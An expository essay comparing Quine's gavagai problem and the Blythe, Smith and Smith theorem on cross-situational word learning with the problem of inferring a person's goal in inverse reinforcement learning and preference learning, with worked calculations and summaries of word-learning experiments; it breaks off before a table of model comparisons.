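# Inferring a person's intended goal from weak plausibility rankings and varied evidence, compared with word learning

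## Guessing what a word means and guessing what a person wants

A child has to work out what a new word means from the occasions when people use it. An AI system often has to work out the goal of the person it serves in a similar way, from what the person does, demonstrates or approves of. In both cases, the evidence can in principle fit infinitely many answers. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014) proved in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* that a learner can still find a word's meaning if it can rank the candidates by plausibility, even very weakly, and combine many uses of the word. Whether something similar holds for goals depends on how similar the two problems are.

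### Quine's linguist

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs by and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a provisional translation, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker agrees. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells the example with a speaker who agrees when a rabbit of another colour appears and disagrees when an owl appears. The owl rules out "animal", and the second rabbit rules out any translation that names the first rabbit's colour.

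Psychologists usually take this story to show that infinitely many meanings fit any single occasion. Odd combinations such as "rabbit or spark plug" and "rabbit or the number 17" are enough to make the list endless. But evidence can rule out such candidates. For example, a learner can reject "rabbit or spark plug" as soon as the speaker looks at a spark plug and says no.

Blythe and colleagues point out that Quine never wrote that each use of a word has infinitely many possible meanings, and he was worried instead about candidate meanings that always fit exactly the same occasions. "Gavagai" might apply to undetached parts of rabbits, to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so more examples of rabbits or owls won't show which meaning is right.

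The linguist could try to settle the meaning by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. Quine replied that the linguist would first have to translate "is the same as", and that the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor made stronger versions of this objection to Quine. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard sided with Quine because an interpreter can always save an odd translation by adjusting the others. Similarly, an observer can defend almost any guess about what a person wants by changing the assumptions about how the person thinks.

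Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) explains why he did not settle for the milder claim that we lack evidence. For Quine, saying that "gavagai" refers to rabbits only means choosing a translation scheme that pairs it with our word "rabbit", so there is no hidden relation that the evidence could fail to reveal. Blythe and colleagues start from the ordinary view that a word has one true meaning, the target, and they treat every other meaning that still fits the evidence as a rival. Researchers who study goals make the same assumption about what a person wants, and a reader who fully accepts Quine's view will reject it. Quine's student Donald Davidson took a less radical view, comparing rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers.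 Some rival goals are similarly harmless because they describe the same aim in different words.

Despite all this, the linguist still writes "rabbit". In a passage that the blog post *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes, Quine attributes the choice to an implicit maxim that a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against its background. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, quotes a later, longer list, in which the translator prefers to credit the speakers with reasonable beliefs and with a language simple enough for them to have learned. These preferences rank meanings by plausibility. Quine thought them indispensable in practice but denied that they had any objective basis. When two meanings fit every possible occasion equally well, the linguist can choose between them only by such a ranking, because no evidence favors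 either one.

### Rival goals

Suppose a household robot watches a woman tidy her desk. She files the loose papers, puts the pens in a mug and carries out a coffee cup. She may want a tidy desk or room to unroll a map. She may be searching for a lost letter, expecting a visitor or putting off a phone call. Here too the list has no end, because we can add arbitrary conditions to any goal. For example, she might want the desk tidy until the end of the year and covered in paper after that.

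Watching her on other days would rule out many of these explanations. If she keeps tidying after the letter turns up, she was not only searching for it. If she tidies when nobody is due, the visitor is a poor explanation. Two hypotheses are separable if some available evidence would tell them apart. If the only available evidence is what she does in June, a lasting wish for tidiness is not separable from one that ends in December, although asking her might tell them apart.

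Other rival goals, like the rabbit parts, fit the same evidence as the intended one. If one goal awards ten points for a tidy desk, another awards twenty, and neither awards points for anything else, someone who always picks the best option would act identically under both. A goal that gives every outcome the same score also fits her behaviour, though trivially, because a person who is indifferent to everything has no reason not to tidy.

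People start guessing at goals very young. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes experiments in which 18-month-old infants saw an adult try and fail to do something, and then did what the adult had been attempting. In related experiments, adults pulled a barbell-shaped object apart by hand, and children who could not grip an oversized one pursued the same goal with a different movement, clasping one end between their knees. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) reports that researchers assume such inferences draw on both the movements an observer sees and the observer's prior expectations, but disagree about how much each contributes.

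In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis treated words and goals as parts of one problem. He asked what a man called Karl believes, what he desires, and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis wanted interpreters to settle the beliefs and desires first. But an action doesn't reveal a belief or a desire separately. In an example of Davidson's, a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants it to taste better and believes that sage will improve it. A cook who added sage believing that it ruins a stew would have to want something quite different. To infer a goal, then, a learner needs a model of the person, meaning an assumption about how the person's goal produces their choices.

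Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) have already applied the gavagai argument to AI in *Concept Alignment*. They argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values, because they may use the same word for different things. One of their examples is a system that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. This is a milder case than Quine's, because the problem came from evidence that was too uniform. A photograph of a wolf on grass would separate the two meanings.

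### The formal vocabulary

Most work on goal inference borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. An environment consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In the desk example, the states are the possible arrangements of the papers, and the actions include filing a paper and leaving it. Filing might succeed nineteen times in twenty, with the paper falling on the floor the other time.

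A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "file a paper if there is one on the desk, otherwise rest". A reward function is the formal stand-in for a goal. It gives a number to each step, meaning a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows: say, 1 when a paper reaches the tray and −1 when it lands on the floor. The discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total that a stretch of behaviour earns, its return, is

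G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ for the next, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Driving is a typical use, because few people could write down exactly how a good driver trades speed against caution, but a learner can watch one drive. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, so the learner only has to find the weights. The problem generally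 has no unique solution. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that this is true even when the learner knows the optimal behaviour perfectly.

A learner can also ask for judgements. In learning from pairwise comparisons, a person sees two stretches of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. People make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close. The usual way to represent this is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

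P(A preferred to B) = exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B)))

The right-hand side equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))), so only the difference between the two returns matters. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose β is 1, filing the papers has a return of 2, and piling them on a chair has a return of 1. The woman will then prefer filing about 73 times in 100. If the difference were 3, she would prefer it about 95 times in 100, and if the returns were equal, she would choose at random.

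The frequency of her errors shows how far apart the options are, whereas a judge who never erred would reveal only their order. A learner who knows β could therefore tell the ten-point goal from the twenty-point goal after all, given enough comparisons. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the errors having precisely the form the formula assumes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such comparisons. In the version *RENEW* (2026) describes, people label pairs of behaviour segments, marking one as better or both as equal. For a chatbot, the segments are two answers to the same request, such as two summaries of a letter. Developers then adjust a reward model, a program that assigns rewards, until its Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. They then usually train a second system to earn high scores from the reward model.

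In these terms the two problems line up as follows.

| | Learning a word | Inferring a goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner wants to know | What a word such as "gavagai" means | What goal a person has |
| Hypothesis | A meaning | A reward function |
| Target | The meaning that the speaker intends | The goal that the person intends |
| A rival | "Undetached rabbit part" | "Find the lost letter" |
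| Episode | One use of the word | One choice, demonstration or judgement |
| Source of the ranking | The child's heuristics: follow the speaker's gaze, expect names for whole objects, expect one name per thing | The learner's ranking of reward functions |
| Link from target to evidence | How speakers use words | The model of the person |

For Blythe and colleagues, plausibility is the probability that the learner thinks a candidate fits in a given episode. It differs from a prior probability, which is the learner's degree of belief before seeing any evidence. A single episode can also be stronger evidence in word learning than in inferring goals. In the simplest model of word learning, a learner rules out a meaning for good if it does not seem to fit one use of the word. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, no single choice rules out any reward function, because a person with almost any goal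 might have chosen that way by mistake.

### What it means to pin down a goal

The strictest aim is to recover the exact reward function, including whether an outcome is worth ten points or twenty. Most purposes don't require this much precision. Similarly, a child who thought "rabbit" meant undetached rabbit parts would still point at the right animals.

A more modest aim is to find a reward function good enough for a given task. Skalse and colleagues make this precise. Let R* be the true reward function and f(R*) the unlimited evidence it would produce. A learner who fits this evidence perfectly may end up with any reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). Let g(R) be whatever the task requires, such as the best policy under R. The evidence suffices for the task if f(R′) = f(R*) always implies g(R′) = g(R*). For example, the choice between ten and twenty points doesn't matter for a robot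 that only has to tidy. Similarly, a goal is identifiable from some kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind determines it, apart from differences we have agreed beforehand to ignore.

We may also want a reward function that works well enough in new situations. Take the goals "no papers on the desk" and "every paper in the tray". They lead to the same behaviour in an office where the tray is the only place to put paper. In an office with a shredder, a robot that has learned the first goal when the second was intended may shred the tax records. Unlike the child's guess about rabbit parts, the wrong goal is harmless until the surroundings change, when it can do great harm.

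How far the word-learning result carries over to goals depends on four things. The first is whether the learner can obtain evidence that separates the rival goals. The second is whether the rivals' plausibility falls fast enough down the ranking. With a finite list, the learner can wait until every rival has been ruled out, but with an infinite list, some rivals may remain at any given moment even if each is eventually ruled out. The third is whether the intended goal leads in the long run. If the learner has a wrong picture of how the person chooses, another goal may fit the evidence better in episode after episode. The fourth is whether the evidence is honest. Quine's speaker had no reason to mislead the linguist, but people who know that a system will act on their answers may have reasons to exaggerate.

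## How a word can be learned when infinitely many meanings fit

Learners can narrow down a word's meaning by comparing several uses of it, which psychologists call cross-situational learning. In *Cross-situational learning*, Smith, Smith and colleagues give an example in which a word has a target meaning and five rivals, and each use brings to mind the target and three rivals chosen at random. After the first use, three rivals remain. After the second, all three remain with probability 1/10, two with probability 6/10 and one with probability 3/10. At least one rival always remains after two uses, because any two groups of three out of five overlap. Their formula gives an 18% chance that only the target is left after the third use, and a chance above 99% after the thirteenth.

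In *Learning times for large lexicons through cross-situational learning*, Blythe, Smith and Smith (2010) studied how long it takes to learn a whole vocabulary this way when the list of rival meanings is finite. A theorem that Blythe and colleagues published in *Cognition* in 2016 gives the exact condition under which the learner still finishes learning when the list is infinite.

### The model and its two assumptions

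In each episode, the learner's heuristics bring to mind a set of meanings, which can be infinite. The learner keeps only the meanings that have come to mind in every episode so far, and knows the word once just the target meaning is left.

Blythe and colleagues assume that the target meaning comes to mind in every episode and that each rival has some chance, however small, of not coming to mind. The learner does not need to know the rivals' plausibilities, meaning their chances of coming to mind in an episode, or consult a ranking. Less plausible rivals come to mind less often, so they tend to drop out sooner.

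The second assumption is that a learner may think of only some of the meanings that fit. "Animal" fits every time someone uses "rabbit" for a rabbit, and so does "rabbit or spark plug". Quine's linguist could point at a spark plug and ask whether it is a "rabbit", but this learner only listens. A learner who always thought of every fitting meaning could never eliminate either one. In the model, they are eliminated because the learner sometimes fails to think of them. Blythe and colleagues accept that the word could not be learned if a rival meaning always accompanied the target, as Quine feared rabbit parts would.

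By chance, a rival meaning may not be ruled out for any number of episodes, so success is never quite certain. The authors therefore define the learning time t\*(ε) as the number of episodes after which a learner has learned the word with probability 1 − ε. In a large population, ε is the share of learners who are still undecided by then. They count a word as learnable if t\*(ε) is finite, however large, for every ε above zero. They prefer this to the median, which can be finite when nearly half of the learners never learn the word, and to the mean, which can be infinite even when every learner eventually does.

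### The theorem

Number the rivals, usually from the most plausible to the least. The residual plausibility of rival m, written p_m(t), is the probability that it has survived t episodes, given that the learner has already eliminated rivals 1 to m − 1. The probability L(t) that the learner has finished after t episodes is then

L(t) = [1 − p₁(t)] × [1 − p₂(t)] × [1 − p₃(t)] × …

and the learning time is finite if and only if

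p₁(t) + p₂(t) + p₃(t) + … → 0 as t → ∞.

The product comes from the definition of conditional probability. To have eliminated the first ten rivals, a learner must have eliminated the first nine and the tenth. The probability of eliminating all ten is therefore the probability of eliminating the first nine multiplied by 1 − p₁₀(t). Repeating this step for the whole list gives L(t).

Suppose first that the sum goes to zero. Then L(t) approaches 1, because a product of this kind is never smaller than 1 minus the sum. For example, with two rivals at 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 1 minus the sum is 0.7.

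If the sum does not go to zero but keeps returning to 0.1 or more, however long the learner waits, at least 9 learners in 100 never finish. Because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), L(t) is never greater than e raised to minus the sum, so it is at most e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, whenever the sum is at least 0.1. An eliminated rival never returns, so L(t) cannot fall over time and cannot have been higher between those moments. Blythe and colleagues obtain the same two inequalities by writing the logarithm of L(t) as a series.

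The condition is easier to picture when rivals come to mind independently and with the same probability in every episode. A rival with plausibility a_m then survives t episodes with probability a_m^t, and the sum of these probabilities over all rivals is the average number remaining. Each rival's chance of survival shrinks to zero as episodes accumulate, but infinitely many small chances can still add up to a large number, or to infinity, and then the learner does not finish.

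### A ranking that is almost flat

The main example is a power law, a_m = c·m^(−γ), where c is the plausibility of the top rival and γ is a positive number that sets how quickly plausibility declines down the list. In this example, c = 0.99 and γ = 0.01, so plausibility barely declines. The top rival comes to mind 99 times in 100, the thousandth 92 times and the millionth 86 times. A rival that comes to mind half the time would have a rank of about 5 × 10²⁹. The average number of meanings that come to mind in one episode is infinite, as it is for every γ up to 1.

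The learner finishes all the same. After t episodes, the average number of surviving rivals is

0.99^t × (1 + 2^(−0.01t) + 3^(−0.01t) + …).

Up to the hundredth episode, the series in brackets has no finite sum, and infinitely many rivals remain. An average of about 36 remain after 101 episodes, and about 18 after 102. By episode 200, 79% of learners have finished, and by episode 300, 94% have. The number of rivals falls this way because repetition magnifies small differences between them. The millionth rival is only 13% less likely than the top one to come to mind in a single episode, but a trillion times less likely to come to mind 200 times in a row.

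Late in the process, nearly all the learners who have not finished still have to rule out the top rival. It survives t episodes with probability 0.99^t, so it takes about ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) ≈ 458 episodes for 99% of learners to finish. Including all the other rivals in the product raises the figure only to about 463. Blythe and colleagues checked the approximation by simulation with up to 16,777,216 rivals, about 14 million of which come to mind in an average episode. For ε below 0.01, the learning time did not depend on the number of rivals.

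If the top rival came to mind 999 times in 1,000, the same formula would give about 4,600 episodes. When there are infinitely many rivals, it is also impossible to finish within the first 1/γ episodes. For example, if the top rival came to mind 9 times in 10, the formula would give 44 episodes, but with infinitely many rivals and γ = 0.01, the learner would need 101.

The top rival had already been found to slow learning in models with finite lists. Vogt (2012), in *Exploring the Robustness of Cross-Situational Learning Under Zipfian Distributions*, simulated learners for whom each word had 100 possible rivals, some much more common than others. To learn 60,000 words, a learner had to hear about 100 million words when 10 rivals were present in each episode, and 2.9 billion when 20 were present.

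Reisenauer, Smith and Blythe (2013), in *Stochastic dynamics of lexicon learning in an uncertain and nonuniform world*, traced the slowdown to each word's most common competing meaning, which is almost always present when episodes contain many meanings. They found that learning speeds up if the learner assumes that no two words share a meaning, because learning one word then rules out its meaning for all the others. This lets the learner acquire the whole vocabulary in about the time it takes to hear every word once. For 60,000 words, learning takes longer than this only if each word's most common competing meaning is present in at least 99.99% of the episodes in which the word is heard.

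### Rankings that thin out too slowly

Suppose instead that the ranking is flat, so every rival has the same plausibility a. Each rival survives t episodes with probability a^t. Although this probability may be tiny, it applies to infinitely many rivals, so infinitely many survive at every stage and the learner never rules them all out.

With a finite number M of equally plausible rivals, the learner does finish. Holehouse and Blythe (2018), in *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory*, give a formula for this case. For a single word, with time counted in episodes, it becomes

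t\* = ln[1 − (1 − ε)^(1/M)] / ln a.

The time grows only with the logarithm of M. When a is 0.99, making the list a thousand times longer adds about 690 episodes.

Blythe and colleagues show that a word isn't always learnable when plausibility falls towards zero down the list. Their example is a ranking that declines logarithmically, with a_m = c·ln 2 / ln(m + 1). At first this ranking looks much stronger than the power law. With c = 0.9, the millionth rival comes to mind in fewer than 5 episodes in 100, compared with 86 under the power law. The power law gives the lower plausibility only beyond a rank of about 10³⁰⁴.

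Learning fails under the logarithmic ranking because the number of rivals grows too fast as plausibility falls. About a thousand rivals have a plausibility above 0.09, about a million are above 0.045, and about a trillion are above 0.0225. Each time the plausibility halves, the number of rivals is squared. Under the power law, halving the plausibility multiplies the number of rivals by a fixed factor. When γ is 0.01 that factor is 2¹⁰⁰, but a learner can overcome any fixed factor by waiting for more episodes. Under the logarithmic ranking, no number of episodes is enough. For any t, (ln m)^t eventually grows more slowly than m, so the survival probabilities far down the list are larger than the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum, and so they have no finite sum either.

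For c = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, Blythe and colleagues estimate that the learning time stays at its usual value, about 44 episodes, unless there are at least 10¹⁸ rivals, so in practice a learner would not notice the effect. This estimate is cautious. If we group the rivals by the number of digits in their rank, each group adds less to the sum than the one before until the ranks have about 19 digits. The contributions then start to grow, but from such a small value that the list would need roughly 10¹¹² rivals to double the share of learners who fail.

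The next table shows how many episodes it takes for 99% of learners to finish under each of the three rankings, calculated with the product formula. In each ranking, the top rival comes to mind 99% of the time.

| Number of rivals | Flat ranking | Logarithmic ranking | Power law, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 458 | 458 | 458 |
| 1,000 | 1,145 | 458 | 463 |
| 1 million | 1,832 | 458 | 463 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4,582 | 458 | 463 |
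| Infinitely many | never | never | 463 |

Only the last row distinguishes the logarithmic ranking from the power law. Even with a flat ranking, learning a word against 10¹⁸ rivals takes only ten times as long as learning it against one. So for any list a real learner could meet, the number of rivals is a smaller obstacle than a single rival that is almost always present.

### Meanings that come to mind together

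Real meanings do not come to mind independently. Someone who thinks of a rabbit's ears is likely to think of its tail as well. The result for the power law still holds, because the probability that at least one rival survives is never greater than the sum of the separate survival probabilities, however the rivals are correlated within an episode. About 463 episodes are enough, as long as they are independent of one another. Blythe and colleagues also simulated learners for whom rivals of neighbouring rank tended to come to mind together, and the learning times hardly changed.

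Correlation between episodes slows learning more. If someone tells a long story about a rabbit eating a carrot, both the rabbit and the carrot are present every time the word "rabbit" occurs, so ten uses may teach little more than one. The learning time is expected to grow in proportion to the number of episodes over which the correlation lasts, but to remain finite unless the correlation lasts forever.

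Some correlations speed learning up. If one rival comes to mind only when a more plausible rival does too, any episode that eliminates the more plausible rival also eliminates the other. Once the learner has eliminated every rival above it, the less plausible one is gone too, so its residual plausibility is zero. Blythe and colleagues call such meanings shadowed. In the extreme case, each rival comes to mind only if all the more plausible ones do, so eliminating the top rival eliminates the whole infinite list. The probability of having finished is then 1 − a₁^t.

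The authors suggest that Quine's strange meanings are excellent candidates for shadowing, because anyone who thinks of "undetached rabbit parts" also thinks of "rabbit", which is more plausible. This works when "rabbit" is also wrong. For example, if the word means "white" and a speaker uses it for a cup with no rabbit nearby, that use rules out both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts".

But if the word means "rabbit", then "rabbit" comes to mind in every episode, so the learner never rules it out. The learner can rule out "undetached rabbit parts" only in an episode where they think of rabbits but not of rabbit parts. The second assumption guarantees that such episodes occur, and shadowing doesn't help. If the word really meant "undetached rabbit parts", shadowing would make it impossible to learn, because "rabbit" would also come to mind every time. Shadowing therefore removes strange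 variants of wrong meanings, but not Quine's examples, which are strange variants of the right one.

### When the target is sometimes missed

The first assumption, that the target always comes to mind, is demanding. A child who applies strict elimination will permanently lose the correct meaning after looking the wrong way once. Blythe and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the target comes to mind with probability c′. The rivals have plausibility c′·m^(−γ), for m = 2, 3, …, so each is less likely to come to mind than the target.

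The learner in this version holds one guess at a time. If the guess comes to mind in the next episode, the learner keeps it. Otherwise, the learner switches to whichever meaning in that episode has come to mind most often so far. In 10,000 simulated runs with 100 meanings, learners could still find the target, even when it came to mind in fewer than half of the episodes. Learning slowed as c′ fell, and larger sets of meanings gave similar results.

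A learner who followed this rule literally would abandon even a correct guess the first time the target failed to come to mind, and so would keep leaving the right answer and returning to it. The paper's general claim is about a steadier learner, who picks the meaning that has come to mind most often overall. Simulations with 100 meanings cannot show that this learner succeeds when infinitely many meanings are possible, but a short argument can, provided the episodes are independent.

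The argument uses Chernoff's bound, which estimates the probability that a sum of independent random quantities strays from its expected value (Mulzer, 2018, *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*). Let d be the gap between the target's probability c′ and the top rival's, and let s = c′ − d/2 be the point halfway between them. The target can fail to lead after t episodes only if its count falls below st or some rival's count reaches st. In one common form of the bound, the target's count falls below st with probability at most e^(−td²/2), and the same limit applies to each rival's chance of reaching st. For any finite number of rivals, the sum of these probabilities shrinks to zero as t grows.

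The rest of the list needs a cruder estimate. To reach a count of st, a rival must come to mind in every episode of some set of st episodes. There are at most 2^t such sets, and the rival comes to mind throughout any given one with probability a_m^(st), so it reaches the count with probability at most (2a_m^s)^t. Far enough down the list, a_m^s is below 1/4, and each further episode at least halves this bound. Under the power law, the bounds for all these rivals have a finite sum once t exceeds 1/(γs), and from then on each episode also at least halves the sum. The probability that any rival catches the target therefore goes to zero. This proves that the learner eventually succeeds, but the bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of when. With c′ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, it guarantees 99% success only after tens of millions of episodes, far more than the learner needs.

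Holehouse and Blythe considered another kind of tolerance. Their learner eliminates a meaning only when its association with the word has fallen behind another meaning's by more than a set threshold, and all associations fade with time. Such a learner would rarely eliminate the target meaning just because it failed to come to mind once. But their calculations assume that the target always comes to mind, and they leave open what happens when it doesn't.

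### What a weak ranking costs

Blythe and colleagues give no formula for the learning time when the target is sometimes missed, so the figures that follow are fresh calculations from their model. Take c′ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01 again. The target comes to mind in 50% of episodes and the top rival in 49.65%. On average, the target gains one count on this rival every 290 episodes. Meanwhile chance pushes the difference between the two counts up and down by about 0.707 per episode, which builds up to about 0.707√t after t episodes. For the target to be ahead with 99% probability, its expected lead must be 2.326 times as large as this fluctuation:

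0.00345t = 2.326 × 0.707√t, which gives t ≈ 227,000.

The remaining rivals add only about one failure in 10,000, so the failure rate again depends almost entirely on the top rival. If the target had come to mind every time, a strict eliminator facing the same rivals would have finished after 101 episodes. That learner rules out a rival the first time it is absent, whereas a learner who compares counts has to wait until a small difference can be distinguished from noise.

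Learning time depends heavily on how often the target comes to mind. With the same γ, learning takes about 3,100 episodes if the target comes to mind 99% of the time and about 26,000 if it comes to mind 90% of the time. Strengthening the ranking by raising γ to 0.1, with c′ still at 0.5, cuts the time from 227,000 episodes to about 2,400, and raising γ to 1 cuts it to about 40. Halving the target's lead over the top rival generally makes learning take four times as long.

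These numbers are large compared with how often a child hears most words. Holehouse and Blythe take 142 million words as a mid-range estimate of what a child hears in 18 years. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. In a vocabulary of 60,000 words, about 26,000 would occur at least 463 times, the number the strict learner needs in the power-law example, but only the 54 or so most common would occur at least 227,000 times. So a child with a ranking this weak, who also missed the target half the time, would learn very few words, even though every word is learnable in the theorem's sense.

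The theorem allows plausibility to decline so slowly that nearly every meaning comes to mind every time. But it requires that the number of rivals not grow too fast as their plausibility falls, and that the target come to mind more often than any single rival. *Cross-situational* studies generally rely on this last condition, which *What have we learned from 15 years of research* describes as the assumption that a word is more likely to occur with its own meaning than with any other. If a rival comes to mind in 51% of episodes and the target in 50%, a learner who compares counts will settle on the rival, and more episodes will make the mistake more certain.

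Broad meanings can make specific words hard to learn, because "animal" fits whenever "rabbit" does and many other times too. Blythe and colleagues note that learners would need some further preference, such as one for narrower meanings, before a specific meaning like "rabbit" could rank first. However, the correct meaning does not have to rank first from the first episode. A child who already knows the word "animal", and assumes that no two words share a meaning, can rule out "animal" as the meaning of the new word, and "rabbit" may then rank first.

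## How people learn words from several situations

The learner in the theorem keeps every candidate meaning until an episode rules it out. A person who hears a new word twice, three days apart, may remember much less. Psychologists agree that people can combine evidence from several uses of a word, but disagree about whether learners keep many candidate meanings in mind or only one.

### Learning from ambiguous pictures

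Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, taught 38 students 18 invented words at a time. In the hardest condition, each episode showed four pictures of uncommon objects while a synthetic voice spoke four words, in an order unrelated to the pictures' positions. Each word occurred six times, always with its own object, and the session took less than six minutes. The students then heard one word at a time and chose among four pictures. They got almost 10 of the 18 words right, compared with 4.5 expected from guessing. With three pictures per episode they got more than 13 right, and with two pictures more than 16. Before the test, many had said they were sure they had learned nothing.

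A learner with perfect memory would have done much better. In the hardest condition, any given wrong object appears in about 18% of a word's episodes. The chance that it appears in six in a row is about 3 in 100,000, so a learner who ruled out every object missing from any of a word's episodes would fail on only about one word in 2,000. If the students either knew a word or guessed blindly, they knew about seven of the 18 words.

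In a second experiment, students learned about 5.5 of nine words after hearing each one 12 times, and about 9.5 of 18 words after hearing each one six times. The larger vocabulary offset the fewer repetitions by making wrong objects less plausible. With 18 words, a given wrong object appears in less than a fifth of a word's episodes, compared with more than a third with nine words.

Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested 28 infants of about 12 months and 27 of about 14 months. The infants saw 30 slides, each with two coloured shapes and two spoken words, and heard each of six words ten times in less than four minutes. The experimenters then played one word repeatedly while showing two shapes, and recorded where the infants looked. Forty-six of the 55 infants looked longer, on average, at the correct shape. In each age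 group the preference was reliable for four of the six words.

Smith and colleagues recorded adults' choices after every use of a word. Learning became slower and less reliable as the number of candidate meanings grew. When there were few candidates, people mostly ruled out any meaning that didn't fit every use. When there were many, or when uses of different words alternated, their choices looked more like a rough count of which meaning had come up most often. They suggest that both patterns come from one simple mechanism that strengthens links between words and meanings.

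### One guess at a time

A much simpler learner could also produce the results with students and infants. It guesses one meaning, checks that guess the next time the word occurs, and guesses again if the first was wrong. It also does better with two pictures than with four, because a blind guess between two is more likely to be right. We therefore can't distinguish this learner from the more complex one by final scores alone.

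In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) showed adults 40-second videos of parents talking to infants in everyday life. The videos were silent except for a beep where the parent had said a common noun or verb. At least half of the viewers guessed the word in only 7% of the videos, and fewer than a third guessed it in 90% of them. The words in those 7% were all nouns that name whole objects, such as "ball".

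In their second experiment, 64 adults saw five videos for each mystery word, with an invented word such as "vash" in place of the beep. Three groups saw the same five videos, but the one informative video came first, third or last. People who saw it first ended with 37% of the words right, compared with 9% when it came third and 10% when it came last, although a learner who remembered everything would finish equally well informed in any order. Guesses from the informative video itself were right 66% of the time when it came first, but only 22% when it came last. In a third experiment, a break of one to three days before the last video raised that 22% to 47%, apparently because people had forgotten their earlier wrong guesses.

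Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, found the same pattern with simple pictures. Fifteen students heard 12 invented words five times each, and each time clicked on one of five pictures. The right kind of object was always on the screen, and no wrong kind appeared with a word more than twice. When a word came up again, students chose correctly nearly half the time if their last guess had been right, but no more often than chance if it had been wrong. For example, a student who had wrongly taken "zud" to mean "door" showed no sign of remembering, when a bear appeared again, that a bear had also been on the screen before.

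After a wrong guess, students did no better when the earlier screen had shown only two pictures and so left just one alternative to remember. In another experiment, eight of the 12 words appeared with only two pictures for at least their first two uses. When two such screens for a word came in a row, students' choices after a mistake stayed close to chance, but they looked longer at the right object. So they remembered a little about the picture they had not chosen, though it hardly affected what they clicked on.

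People often forgot their own guesses too. If a learner recalls the last guess with probability α and otherwise picks blindly among n pictures, the learner repeats a right guess with probability

α + (1 − α)/n.

With five pictures, students were right 41% of the time after a first right guess, which gives α ≈ 0.26. After two right guesses in a row, they were right 77% of the time, which gives α ≈ 0.71. Confirmation therefore makes a guess much easier to remember.

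Clicking may push people to commit to a single answer. Trueswell and colleagues had 47 other students watch the first three uses of each word without clicking, and their accuracy on the fourth was about the same. Clicking therefore probably doesn't have a large effect on learning, but the result doesn't show what these students remembered. A separate problem is that adults watching the videos may overlook what the child on screen finds most interesting.

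Wang, Luo and Li report in *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning* that children of these ages keep a single meaning for a word when it is clear what the speaker is referring to.

### Pursuing a favourite meaning

A learner who keeps only the latest guess about a word can lose a correct meaning when a single situation doesn't fit it. *The Pursuit of Word Meanings* (Stevens, Gleitman and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a child who knows that a "bat" is for hitting balls. On a trip to the zoo, the child would hear the word used for an animal, drop the first meaning, and have to relearn it at the next ball game. The child would also drop the meaning if someone asked "Where is the bat?" when none was in sight.

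Gleitman and Trueswell had defended the single-guess account in the earlier papers. In their new model, called Pursuit, the learner keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every meaning guessed so far, but checks only the one with the highest score. If that meaning fits, its score A rises to A + r(1 − A), where r is a small learning rate, and the learner ignores everything else in view. If it does not fit, its score falls to (1 − r)A, and the learner picks one of the meanings in view at random and raises the new meaning's score using the first formula.

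Suppose "mipen" has fitted an elephant three times, and then someone says it with only a cat and a dog in view. A learner who keeps only one guess switches to the cat or the dog. A Pursuit learner lowers the elephant's score slightly, gives a small score to one of the new animals, say the cat, and usually tries the elephant again next time. A Pursuit learner can also recover from a bad start. The score of its favourite meaning drifts towards the share of episodes in which that meaning fits, so a favourite that fits six times in ten ends up near 0.6. A correct meaning that fits every time can overtake it, because the learner sometimes picks the correct meaning when the favourite fails.

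Stevens and colleagues compared several models with the results of Yu and Smith's first experiment. The table shows the share of words each got right in the final test. The last column covers two models that track every meaning in view.

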